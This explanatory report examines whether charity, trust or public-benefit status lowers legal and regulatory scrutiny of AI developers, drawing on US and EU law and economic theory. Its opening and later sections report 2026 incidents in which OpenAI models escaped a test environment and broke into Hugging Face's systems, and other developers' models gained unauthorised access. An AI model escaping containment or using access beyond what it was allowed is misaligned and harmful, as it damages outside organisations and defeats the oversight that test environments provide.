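# Does nonprofit or mission-driven status reduce oversight of AI developers?

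## What nonprofit and mission-driven status mean, and who supervises each

Some leading AI developers are legally tied to a public purpose. A charity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a charter that names the long-term benefit of humanity as one of its aims, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects part of its board. Google and Meta, which compete with both, are ordinary companies. Officials, judges and the public have to decide how closely to check each of them. Disputes over nonprofit hospitals and universities have long raised the suspicion that people check an organisation less closely when it has a good cause.

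Suppose two developers, one controlled by a charity and the other an ordinary company, each test an unreleased model in a computing environment they believe is sealed off from the internet. Each model escapes and breaks into another company's servers. Does the charity's developer face fewer investigations, more lenient officials or a more forgiving public? In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's reorganisation.

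### Nonprofit, charity and public benefit corporation

A nonprofit may charge for its services, pay its managers well and make a large profit, but it may not distribute that profit to owners or insiders, so it has no shareholders. Some nonprofits get most of their income from sales. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, gives the examples of Civica, which makes generic drugs, and AAA, the American motoring association, which funds its activities with a roadside assistance business.

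Nonprofit status comes from state law and does not by itself exempt an organisation from federal income tax, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Applying for Tax Exemption* from the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority. A charity is a nonprofit with public purposes that also meets the conditions of section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two tests. First, the founding documents must limit the organisation to exempt purposes, such as charity, science or education, and dedicate its assets to such a purpose if it ever dissolves. Second, its activities must primarily serve that purpose. An educational body founded to study history and immigration fails the second test if it only traces one family's genealogy and only that family can join. Charities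 are also banned from "private inurement", the flow of their earnings to insiders, and any amount is grounds for losing the exemption.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that has shareholders and pays taxes. Its charter names a public benefit, which directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that preceded its sale of shares to the public, describes a balance among the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its named benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Ordinary businesses also use the form. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva, which became a PBC in 2021, eight years after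 it went public. A conversion like Veeva's gives directors a new duty but adds no new public supervisor. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests.

"Mission-driven" is looser than any of these terms. It applies to any organisation that says it exists to serve a public purpose, whatever its legal form. Google's 2004 share prospectus included its motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force.

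### The forms that AI developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a hybrid structure, in which a charity or a purpose trust (a trust that exists to pursue a stated aim) holds control rights over a company with investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation held only 26% of the shares when the company finished reorganising in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft, so its power comes from special voting rights, not ownership. A committee of the Foundation's board also oversees safety at both the charity and the business. Anthropic has five trustees, who elect directors through a class of stock that pays them nothing. Google and Meta have neither a charity nor a trust above them. Hybrids existed before AI companies. For example, a foundation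 controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and a trust company that manages the endowment of a school for low-income children controls the chocolate maker Hershey.

### Who can call each to account

The supervisors differ by legal form. A hybrid like OpenAI's combines two columns of this table, because it contains a charity and a PBC.

| Supervisor | Charity | PBC | Ordinary company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
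| Federal tax authority (IRS) | Checks purpose and private gain; can tax insiders or revoke the exemption | Collects tax | Collects tax |
| State attorney general, as supervisor of charities | Enforces the stated purpose and protects charitable assets | No role | No role |
| Consumer, antitrust and other general law enforcers, state and federal | Yes, unless a law exempts charities | Yes | Yes |
| Shareholders | None | Elect directors; can sue, including over the public benefit | Elect directors; can sue |
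| Securities regulator | No shares to list | Demands regular disclosure if listed | Demands regular disclosure if listed |

The IRS's special powers over charities mostly concern money. Until 1996, its main sanction against a public charity (one that draws on many sources of support) was to revoke its tax exemption. Congress then added a tax on insiders who take more from the charity than they give in return. A director who receives $1 million more than their work is worth owes 25% of the excess, or $250,000, and another 200%, or $2 million, if the excess isn't corrected in time. A manager who knowingly took part owes 10%, up to $20,000 per transaction. Private foundations, which draw on few donors, face stricter rules. None of these penalties would apply to a dangerous experiment that enriched nobody.

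State attorneys general (AGs), the states' chief legal officers, are the primary regulators of US nonprofits, according to Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025). They hold a charity to its stated purpose and keep its assets in charitable use. If a for-profit company takes over those assets, it generally has to pay their fair market value to another charity, according to Beaty's *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (2024). AG oversight matters more because the people a charity is meant to help usually lack standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. For example, a member of the public cannot ordinarily sue the OpenAI Foundation for neglecting its mission to benefit humanity.

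The scope of this supervision depends on what the charity promised. In its tax filings, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", so a careless test could count as a failure to pursue that mission. If a university with a general educational purpose ran the same test, its attorney general could have much weaker grounds to act.

AGs also enforce laws that apply to everyone, a role separate from supervising charities. The California AG, Rob Bonta, acted as a charity supervisor when he spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's plans to reorganise. He announced the result, with concessions on charitable assets and safety, in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In November 2026, he sued both the charity and the business over the Hugging Face attack, as ABC News reported in *California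 sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). That suit relied on California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply equally to a company with no charity above it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that AI developers bear responsibility for acting safely "like any business".

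Most obviously, a charity lacks shareholders to supervise it. Shareholders elect directors, put forward proposals and inspect books, and corporate lawyers treat these powers as the main check on self-serving managers. Shareholders may not restrain a risky experiment, however, since a test that speeds up a product may also raise the share price. The public probably benefits more from the disclosure that comes with a stock market listing than from shareholders' powers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that Anthropic's listing would bring out "a lot more information", because many people would be asking the company questions. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, while OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing that June, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

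### How status could lower scrutiny, or raise it

The law can reduce scrutiny directly by exempting nonprofits or noncommercial bodies. If a safety statute covered only commercial developers, the charity in the example could run its test without breaking that statute, and an inspector could not intervene under it. Exemptions are the easiest route to lower scrutiny to detect because anyone can read the text of the law. An exemption for a charity does not necessarily cover a for-profit company it controls, so whether the statute applies may depend on which of the two ran the test.

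Enforcement leniency occurs when the law applies but officials or judges treat a charity more gently. They might open fewer cases, accept an apology in place of a fine, or assume that the charity's board meant well. It is much harder to see, since officials rarely record why they left someone alone. Statements about it are also easy to misread. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Beaty that regulators "will often defer to the business judgment" of a nonprofit's board if its members have no conflict of interest. US courts give the directors of ordinary companies much the same deference, so his remark alone is not evidence that charities are treated more leniently.

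Public trust can reduce oversight indirectly. Customers, journalists and legislators who believe that a developer means well may ask fewer questions, so fewer complaints reach the officials who could act on them. But a developer that makes public promises is also more exposed to a charge of deception, because a prosecutor can compare those promises with the facts. Much of California's case against OpenAI rests on the allegation that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled its customers and the public.

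Nonprofit status can also add supervision, because a charity has duties and supervisors that an ordinary company lacks. OpenAI's reorganisation is the clearest case among AI developers. By Not For Private Gain's count, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing it. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Meta has no charitable purpose for an attorney general to protect, so it could reorganise its subsidiaries without that review. Jill Horwitz, a law professor who has studied mergers between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, argued to Axios that mixed structures need such oversight and that the organisation itself should pay for it. Someone still has to enforce these duties, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's charity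 had dedicated staff to oversee the business.

An organisation can be exempt from some rules and face added supervision at the same time. A charity might fall outside one agency's pricing rules and still have to explain every sale of its assets to its attorney general. It could well face more checking than a company over its assets and less over its prices, so the net effect has to be worked out for each kind of conduct.

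### Why the answer needs a comparison

Reduced scrutiny means less checking, or milder treatment, than an otherwise identical ordinary company would get for the same conduct. The main difficulty is establishing that the conduct is the same. Case counts can't show whether officials are lenient toward charities unless someone also measures misconduct, because charities may face fewer cases only because fewer of them break the rules. Suppose 10 of every 100 charities and 20 of every 100 companies break the rules, and officials open cases against 2 of those charities and 4 of those companies. Charities then face half as many cases, but rule-breakers in both groups have the same one-in-five chance of being pursued.

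The AI incidents of 2026 are a poor natural test of how legal status affects oversight, even though they involved one developer under a charity, one with a purpose trust and one ordinary company. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident, in which around 700 of its AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. A harsher response to OpenAI could therefore reflect the harm done rather than its charity. Similarly, the 42 state AGs who, as Stan reported, were investigating OpenAI in June 2026 over user safety, data practices and child protection might have investigated any company with a product as popular as ChatGPT. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that the Delaware Department of Justice, which had approved the reorganisation a year earlier, had subpoenaed OpenAI. That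 earlier role makes it more plausible that the subpoena reflects added supervision, though an ordinary company whose models had attacked another firm might have received one too.

Better comparisons hold more factors constant. Researchers can match nonprofit and for-profit organisations of similar size in the same market, or follow one organisation before and after it changes its legal form. They can also give volunteers descriptions of misconduct that are identical except for the offender's label. But matched organisations may still differ in unrecorded ways, a change of legal form usually brings new managers and money, and volunteers reading a short description face none of the pressures a prosecutor does.

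High public trust in charities is weaker evidence than any of these. People may trust charities more because charities behave better, in which case less checking might be a sensible use of inspectors' time, or because they assume an attorney general already supervises them. Officials need not share the public's opinion, or act on it if they do. To show that trust lowers scrutiny, a study has to link it to officials, judges or the public treating a charity more leniently than a comparable company, for example by skipping an inspection or reducing a penalty.

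## Economic theories of why altruistic organisations are trusted

Economists have argued that we can expect nonprofits to behave better than ordinary companies, at least in one respect, because they are banned from distributing surplus to the people who control them.

### Contract failure

In 1980 the law professor Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure", which happens when buyers can't judge a service well enough to bargain over it or complain afterwards. A patient rushed to hospital can't shop around, and parents may struggle to tell how well a college teaches. If an ordinary firm secretly cuts quality, its owners keep the savings. A nonprofit's managers can make the same cut, but they can't legally keep the savings, so buyers have less to fear from them.

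The theory explains only some nonprofits. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, by Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund, notes that customers can easily judge what many foundation-controlled businesses sell, such as Carlsberg's beer and Hershey's chocolate. College rankings have made even education easier to assess. In a reply to a critic, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically sell than for those they fund through donations. A patient at least experiences the treatment, while someone who pays for a stranger's meals may never learn whether the stranger ate. Ira Ellman went further in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, arguing that the idea applies only to donors and confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. On his view, it would not apply to most users of ChatGPT or Claude, who are customers.

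### How the ban could protect quality

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models why even a completely selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form. The founder first picks a legal form, then sells a product at a price that reflects the quality buyers expect, and afterwards decides how good to make it. No court can verify the quality. Cutting it saves money but harms the founder in non-financial ways, such as a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. The founder of a for-profit firm keeps the savings as cash. The founder of a nonprofit can only spend them on perquisites, such as a better office or longer holidays, which are worth less to the founder than cash.

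Let *c(q)* be the cost of producing quality *q*, *b* the non-financial loss to the founder from each unit of quality withheld, and *d* the value to the founder of a dollar of perks, which is less than 1. The founder of a for-profit firm raises quality until the cost of one more unit, *c′(q)*, equals *b*. A nonprofit's founder gives up perks worth only *d* for each dollar spent on quality, and so raises quality until *d·c′(q) = b*. Because each extra unit of quality costs more than the last, the nonprofit provides higher quality.

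Suppose perfect quality is 5, quality *q* costs *q²/2* to produce, *b* is 2 and *d* is 0.5. An ordinary founder chooses quality 2 and a nonprofit's founder chooses 4. Buyers would pay 26 for perfect quality and 5 less for each unit of quality they expect to be missing.

| | Ordinary firm | Nonprofit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 11 | 21 |
| Production cost | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 9 | 13 |
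| Value of the surplus to the founder | 9 | 6.5 |
| Non-financial cost of missing quality | 6 | 2 |
| Founder's net gain | 3 | 4.5 |

The selfish founder does better with the nonprofit, because buyers pay more when they expect less cheating. That advantage disappears in a very profitable business. If buyers would pay 40 for perfect quality, the founder gains 17 from an ordinary firm and only 11.5 from a nonprofit, which would have to spend a surplus of 27 on perks. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that very profitable firms are unlikely to be nonprofits.

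The result holds only if cheating saves money and hurts a buyer, employee or donor. The founder must also have some non-financial reason not to cheat. If *b* is zero in the example, both founders cut quality to nothing, so the ban strengthens the effect of conscience or concern for reputation but can't replace them. The founder must also be unable to convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company later and keep the surplus. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law made this commitment fairly credible, although they acknowledged some abuses when hospitals converted.

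Even where these conditions hold, buyers may have other protection. A firm may keep quality high to protect its reputation, whatever its legal form, and laboratories can certify diamonds. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect nonprofits mainly where cheating would do great harm and customers or donors can't easily go elsewhere. They cite, for example, evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit homes did. This fits the model, though the two kinds of home may also have had different patients.

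*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, challenges the assumption that the ban on distributing profits makes managers more trustworthy. Low quality takes less effort as well as less money, so a nonprofit's manager can still gain leisure by cheating. This is a serious objection because managers can enjoy leisure without distributing any profits. The ban therefore gives a reason to expect less corner-cutting to save money, but not less carelessness. For example, it doesn't discourage a developer from saving time or effort by not checking whether its test environment is sealed.

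### Why an altruistic monopolist still needs watching

An organisation can raise prices by eliminating competitors without deceiving anyone, so a ban that reduces hidden cheating may do little to prevent it. Philipson and Posner (2009), in *Antitrust in the Not-for-Profit Sector*, argued that nonprofits have the same incentives to restrain trade as for-profit firms, "under plausible assumptions and with possible exceptions". In their model, which Capps, Carlton and David summarise in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits* (2017), a nonprofit values its output for its own sake as well as for the profit it brings.

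Suppose a unit of hospital care costs 40 to provide, and at a price of P patients buy 100 − P units. An ordinary monopolist would charge 70, while competition between ordinary hospitals would push the price down to 40. A hospital that also values each unit of care it provides at 20 would behave as if the cost were 20. It would charge 60 as a monopolist, and competition between such hospitals would push the price down to 20. The altruistic hospitals charge less in both cases, but a merger to monopoly raises their price by 40, compared with 30 for ordinary hospitals.

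The altruists also have a motive to merge. When they compete at a price of 20, their loss of 20 on each unit cancels out the value they place on supplying it. After merging, they earn 20 on each of 40 units and still value the care. They can't pay that profit out as dividends, but they can spend it on whatever they care about. *Antitrust and the Not-For-Profit Sector* (Philipson and Posner, 2001), an earlier version of the argument, makes the same point about patents, which encourage nonprofits to innovate only when the nonprofits can exploit the resulting market power.

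Capps and colleagues showed that the conclusion depends on its assumptions. In the example, competing altruists sell below cost, which is possible only if they have outside wealth to cover the losses. If they instead had to live on their revenue, and cared especially about treating poor patients, a merged hospital could charge insured patients 60 and poor patients 20, using the profit from the first group to subsidise the second. Two competing hospitals couldn't keep this up, because each would undercut the other for insured patients until the price fell to 40 and no money was left for the subsidy. A merger could then benefit society, but only if the hospital could charge the two groups different prices and chose to spend the extra money on the poor. Capps and colleagues did not claim that their assumptions were better than Philipson and Posner's, and concluded that only evidence could settle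 the matter. In California's hospital data, they found no evidence that nonprofits gave more charity care as their market power grew.

Both models could accurately describe the same hospital. A patient might reasonably trust its nurses not to skimp on care, even though a judge has good reason to block its merger with the only other hospital in town. Evidence that nonprofits provide better care would not show that they exploit market power less.

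### When lighter inspection pays, and whom it attracts

Suppose nonprofits do break some rule less often than ordinary firms, and a regulator can't identify violators without inspecting them. Each inspection costs 10, and each missed violation costs the public 100, so inspection is worthwhile when more than 10% of a group violates the rule. If 20 of 100 ordinary firms violate it, inspecting one prevents an expected loss of 20. If 5 of 100 nonprofits violate it, the expected loss is only 5, which is less than the cost of an inspection. So the regulator inspects every ordinary firm and no nonprofits. It misses five violations, which cost 500, but inspecting all the nonprofits would have cost 1,000.

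Firms that intend to break the rule now have a reason to become nonprofits. If five switch, 10 of 105 nonprofits are violators, or 9.5%, and inspecting them still isn't worthwhile. The cost of missed violations doubles to 1,000, while the regulator saves only 50 on inspections. If a sixth switches, the share rises to 11 of 106, or 10.4%, and inspection becomes worthwhile, so the 95 honest nonprofits lose their lighter treatment. If all 20 violators switched, 25 of 120 nonprofits would be violators and the remaining 80 ordinary firms would all be compliant, so the regulator should inspect only the nonprofits.

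Lenience therefore attracts the organisations that least deserve it, and it lasts only while few of them take advantage. How quickly it ends depends on whether the legal form changes behaviour. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a firm that broke rules for money would lose much of its motive if it became a nonprofit, so some firms that converted would start to comply. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* takes the opposite view, that an untrustworthy provider stays untrustworthy and may find the form cheaper to adopt than a trustworthy one. A firm that breaks rules to grow faster or win prestige could also keep its motive, since a nonprofit can pursue both.

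The example also assumes that the regulator knows the violation rates. A regulator that never inspects nonprofits has no obvious way to notice the sixth convert, so it would need to inspect a few at random. Nonprofits might also violate more once they know that nobody is checking, so the 5% rate might not hold without inspections. The regulator also can't use the legal label to identify the five nonprofits that are violators. *Agents Without Principals*, an article in the New York Law School Law Review, describes a similar problem for customers, who can't use the ban on distributing profit to choose between competing nonprofits.

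The size of the harm matters most for AI. A lower chance of violation justifies less inspection only when a single violation does little enough harm to tolerate. If a missed violation does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, inspection is worthwhile whenever more than 1% of a group violates. The regulator should then inspect the nonprofits from the start, even though they are four times less likely than ordinary firms to break the rule.

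### Which premises fail for a hybrid AI developer

Contract failure and Glaeser and Shleifer's model both assume that a nonprofit cannot distribute its profit, but shareholders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses can receive profit. If OpenAI saved $100 million by skipping safety tests and later paid the money out in proportion to the October 2025 shareholdings, its charity would get $26 million and the other $74 million would go to investors and any employees with equity. For a manager whose wealth is mostly in company shares, *d* is close to 1, and at exactly 1 the model predicts no difference in quality between a nonprofit and an ordinary firm.

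The premise can still hold for the people at the top. A trustee or charity director who owns no shares gains no cash when the company cuts corners, so it makes sense to trust that person more on this point than a manager with stock. But this protects only the decisions that people without shares make or actually check, and a trustee who helps to elect Anthropic's board doesn't decide whether a test environment is secure. Regulators would therefore learn more from asking who approves a risky test, and what that person owns, than from the developer's legal form.

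Subscribers can judge whether a chatbot writes good code, but they can't see how its developer tests unreleased models, so part of the service is hidden, as Hansmann's theory requires. But safety also differs from the kind of quality in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, because the victims of a failed test may not be customers. The Hugging Face attack, for example, harmed another company. In the model, a founder accepts the ban on distributing profits because reassured buyers pay a higher price. Outsiders pay nothing, so a developer has much less market incentive to restrict itself for their sake.

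High expected profits also make nonprofit status less attractive to founders. In the worked example, the founder abandoned it when the highest price buyers would pay rose from 26 to 40. OpenAI's move from a charity to a business with shareholders fits that pattern, though the need to raise money for computing would explain the move just as well.

Hwang and Lund's own theory applies better, because it doesn't depend on the ban. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, which opens with Anthropic as its example, they argue that a purpose can direct managers and motivate employees, and so partly replace supervision by shareholders. This could explain why a hybrid is well run, but it is less reassuring to outsiders, since employees who believe that humanity needs their company to lead may accept more risk on everyone else's behalf. Philipson and Posner's argument also applies, for a similar reason.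 A developer that wants to lead because of the good it expects to do can gain from weakening its rivals, just as the altruistic hospitals gained from merging, and its investors would profit too.

A hybrid is also cheaper for a violator to imitate than a pure charity, because its investors keep their claim to the profits. Becoming a PBC is cheaper still, because an existing company can change its charter and keep its shareholders, as Veeva did. If all 200 organisations in the inspection example could adopt a label at almost no cost, the regulator would have little reason to expect a violation rate of only 5% among those that did. If their rate were 20%, the same as for ordinary firms, the regulator should inspect them all.

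## Exemptions for charities written into law, from antitrust to AI

Legislators and judges have exempted charities from parts of antitrust, tort, labour, privacy and copyright law, usually to keep money for charitable work. Several of these exemptions have since disappeared, and almost none of the rest would cover a company that a charity controls.

### The gap in the Federal Trade Commission's powers

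The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The 1914 act that created it bans unfair competition, and now also deceptive practices, by "persons, partnerships, or corporations". The act defines a corporation as a body that carries on business for its own profit or that of its members. A charity normally doesn't do this, so the FTC can't sue it for an advertisement that would be illegal if an ordinary company ran it.

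The leading case began in 1962, when the FTC accused a nonprofit blood bank in Kansas City, a hospital association, its member hospitals and their pathologists of conspiring against commercial blood banks. It ordered them to stop in *In the Matter of Community Blood Bank of the Kansas City Area* (1966), arguing that any organisation whose income exceeds its costs makes a profit. A federal appeals court set the order aside in *Community Blood Bank of the Kansas City Area v. Federal Trade Commission*, where Judge Matthes (1969) held that a charity doesn't make a profit under the FTC Act if it spends its surplus on its purpose and enriches nobody. The FTC could still act against an organisation that had a nonprofit charter but served private gain in practice.

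Congress had included profit for "members" so that businesses couldn't escape the law by acting through a nonprofit trade association. The Supreme Court applied those words in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a case about an association that restricted how its dentists could advertise discounts and quality. All nine justices agreed that the FTC had jurisdiction because the association gave its members substantial economic benefits, such as insurance, marketing and lobbying, but they didn't say how much benefit would be enough. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, a nonprofit can lose its protection in two main ways. It may not really operate for charitable purposes, or its proceeds may benefit for-profit members.

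The law is less clear when the profit goes to a related company. Grand Canyon Education, a publicly traded company, ran a university in Arizona for profit before transferring the campus to a nonprofit in 2018. The FTC alleged that the same man led both, that his pay depended partly on the company's results, and that the nonprofit existed to advance the company's business. A federal trial court still ruled in August 2024 that the FTC couldn't sue the university, according to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's *FTC lacks jurisdiction over nonprofits, even sham ones, court rules* (2024). The judge admitted it was a "debatable call". But the FTC Act mentions only an organisation's own profit and its members', according to GALA's *Federal Court Narrowly Construes FTC Jurisdiction Over Nonprofit Institutions*, an article from a network of advertising lawyers, and the company was not a member of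 the university. The FTC tried again and lost again, according to GALA's *FTC Forges Ahead in Court Battle on FTC Act's Scope*.

The limit can also hamper an investigation before any lawsuit. In March 2026, *FTC's Probes Of Trans Care Orgs Raise Jurisdiction Concerns* (Payne, 2026) reported that legal experts said the agency may have exceeded its authority by demanding information from medical nonprofits.

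The gap is much narrower for antitrust than for deception. The Justice Department can sue or prosecute a nonprofit under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels and monopolies. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld convictions of the American Medical Association and a local medical society for trying to obstruct a nonprofit health plan, according to a case summary by Justia, a legal database. The FTC can review nonprofit hospital mergers under a separate statute. But apart from criminal fraud law, no federal law gives another agency similarly broad power over charities that mislead the public. That work falls mainly to state attorneys general, as in California's suit against OpenAI's charity and business.

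Some members of Congress want the FTC to be able to sue nonprofit hospitals for anticompetitive conduct. More than 48% of US hospitals are nonprofits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Bipartisan bill revives efforts to expand FTC oversight to nonprofit hospitals*. The FTC can already try to stop two of them from merging, but if one later forces insurers to accept all of its clinics or none, only the Justice Department, a state or a private party can sue. In 2023 Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Victoria Spartz proposed letting the FTC sue in such cases, according to *Jayapal, Spartz Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Stop Hospital Mergers* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023). Spartz introduced a similar bill in April 2025, which was still in committee seven months later, according to Congress.wiki's *Combatting Hospital Monopolies Act* (2025). Both bills extend the FTC's authority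 only to hospital organisations, so neither would affect a charity that develops AI.

### Older exemptions in antitrust, tort and labour law

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricted sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods, to protect small shops from large chains. Congress didn't want charities to lose their discounts as a result, so in 1938 it passed the Nonprofit Institutions Act, which still lets charities, schools and hospitals buy supplies at a discount, but only for their own use. In 1976 the Supreme Court decided that nonprofit hospitals could give discounted drugs to the patients they were treating, but couldn't sell them to walk-in customers in competition with pharmacies that had paid more.

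Two acts from the 1990s protect charities from antitrust suits when they agree on the rates they pay on charitable gift annuities. A donor who buys one gives a charity a sum of money and receives a fixed payment every year for life, after which the charity keeps what is left. Many charities paid the rates that a council of charities recommended, and plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit called this price-fixing. Congress responded with the Charitable Gift Annuity Antitrust Relief Act of 1995 and, when the suit continued, the broader Charitable Donation Antitrust Immunity Act of 1997. Supporters argued that people buy these annuities mainly to give money away, and that damages would come out of charitable funds. The protection remains in force, unlike an exemption for universities that agreed on how to award financial aid, which expired in 2022.

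Charitable immunity went much further, because it prevented injured people from suing. The highest court of Massachusetts adopted it in 1876, after a patient blamed Massachusetts General Hospital for badly setting a broken leg. The court reasoned that donors had given money in trust for the sick, so paying damages would divert it. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected the doctrine in 1942, in a suit by a nurse injured by a swinging door at Georgetown University's hospital. Judge Wiley Rutledge argued that charities could buy insurance and that immunity made the victim bear the cost of the charity's carelessness. Most states abandoned the doctrine over the following decades, including California by 1951.

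New Jersey still bars many negligence suits against charities, but only by people who were receiving the charity's services. Massachusetts generally caps damages at $20,000 for harm that a charity causes while directly pursuing its purpose, unless the activity was primarily commercial. Even these laws would give little protection to a charity whose AI attacked an unrelated company during a test. In New Jersey, the company would not have been receiving the charity's services, and in Massachusetts, the charity would have to show that the test was not primarily commercial.

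The clearest example of a legislature reversing an exemption for charities comes from labour law. In 1947 Congress excluded nonprofit hospitals from the federal law that protects workers who organise unions. The exclusion's sponsor, Senator Millard Tydings, argued that it would help hospitals serve people who couldn't afford to pay. A nurse at a for-profit hospital could then ask federal officials to hold a union election, while a nurse at a nonprofit had to rely on state law, if there was any. Congress ended the exclusion in 1974 and instead required unions to give ten days' notice before a strike at any health care institution. The notice requirement protected patients from sudden strikes whoever owned the hospital, while the exclusion had protected them only indirectly and only at nonprofits.

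### Privacy and AI safety laws

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see and delete the personal data a business holds about them, and stop its sale. A "business" must operate for the profit or financial benefit of its owners, so the act exempts most charities. It also has size tests, including annual revenue of roughly $25 million or more. Most other states with general privacy laws exempt nonprofits too. The usual justification is that compliance would take money from charitable work, but this is a weak reason to exempt a large charity, which can leak records as easily as a company can. Colorado's law covers nonprofits, Oregon's has covered most of them since July 2025, and Delaware, where OpenAI's charity is incorporated, exempts only a few kinds of nonprofit.

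The new state laws on AI safety mostly ignore legal form. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. It closely tracks SB 53, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and impose their strictest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SB 53 makes no exception for nonprofits or universities.

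The amended text of New York's act, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. A university that sold access to a model would probably lose the exemption for that activity. Other charities receive no exemption, because the act applies to any "person", which it defines to include companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization".

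The exemption might still leave a gap if a university gave a finished model to a company. An earlier version of the bill, New York State Senate's *S. 6953-A*, would have made anyone who acquired full rights to a model responsible for it. The amended act has no such clause and defines a developer as someone who trained a model or began to, so the company could argue that it is not a developer. The gap is small for now because few universities could afford to train a model that large, but it could widen as computing becomes cheaper.

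The European Union's AI Act exempts certain activities, whatever type of organisation carries them out. It doesn't apply to AI models developed and used solely for scientific research or, in general, to research and testing before a product reaches the market. Legislators wanted to support innovation and respect scientific freedom. Meta can use these exclusions on the same terms as a university, so charities get no special treatment. The exclusion for unreleased products doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which matters for a developer whose test reaches the open internet.

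### Copyright and the LAION case

The German nonprofit LAION won its most significant legal victory so far under copyright law. It had published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description, which companies can use to train AI image generators. To build the dataset, LAION downloaded the images in 2021, used software to check that each one matched its description, and kept only the links and descriptions. One image belonged to the photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued, pointing out that the agency offering his photograph had banned automated downloads on its website.

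German law, following an EU directive, has two exceptions that permit copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. Anyone can use the general exception, but it doesn't cover works whose owners have opted out in a machine-readable form. The research exception has no opt-out, but is open only to research organisations that pursue noncommercial purposes, reinvest all their profits in research or have a state-recognised public mission. Noncommercial status can therefore let a research organisation copy opted-out works that a company could not.

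Kneschke lost in both courts. The first court relied on the research exception and doubted that the general one applied (LG Hamburg, 2024). The appeal court decided that LAION could use both, according to its announcement, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). It accepted the general exception because the agency's opt-out was in ordinary English and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could recognise it in 2021. On that reasoning, LAION would have won even if it had been a company, so the case is weaker evidence of special treatment than it first appears.

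The more serious charge is that AI companies use nonprofits to collect data that they couldn't lawfully collect themselves. The writer Andy Baio called this "data laundering" in 2022. Kneschke alleged that a private company had paid for the dataset and that the company's employees held important posts at LAION. He also cited a 2021 chat in which a LAION founder urged colleagues to hurry, writing that someone at an AI company had given $5,000 and should get the data even if it wasn't ready for the public.

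LAION replied that the company had given it computing resources in its early days, but no money, and had received no privileged access. It said its members were volunteers with jobs elsewhere and its research was genuine. A paper on the dataset had been cited 1,403 times by April 2024. LAION also denied that some of the commercial services Kneschke named had trained on its data, which is hard for a photographer to check from outside.

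German law anticipates part of this problem. A research organisation loses the exception if it works with a private company that has both a decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The appeal court found no decisive influence. It also held that commercial use of the dataset didn't matter, because an open-source approach inherently makes results available to everyone, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a court press release republished by a trade association for picture agencies. The court's reasoning is reasonable if the company only benefits from what everyone can use. But the rule wouldn't cover a company that paid most of a nonprofit's costs without controlling it, even if that company benefited most.

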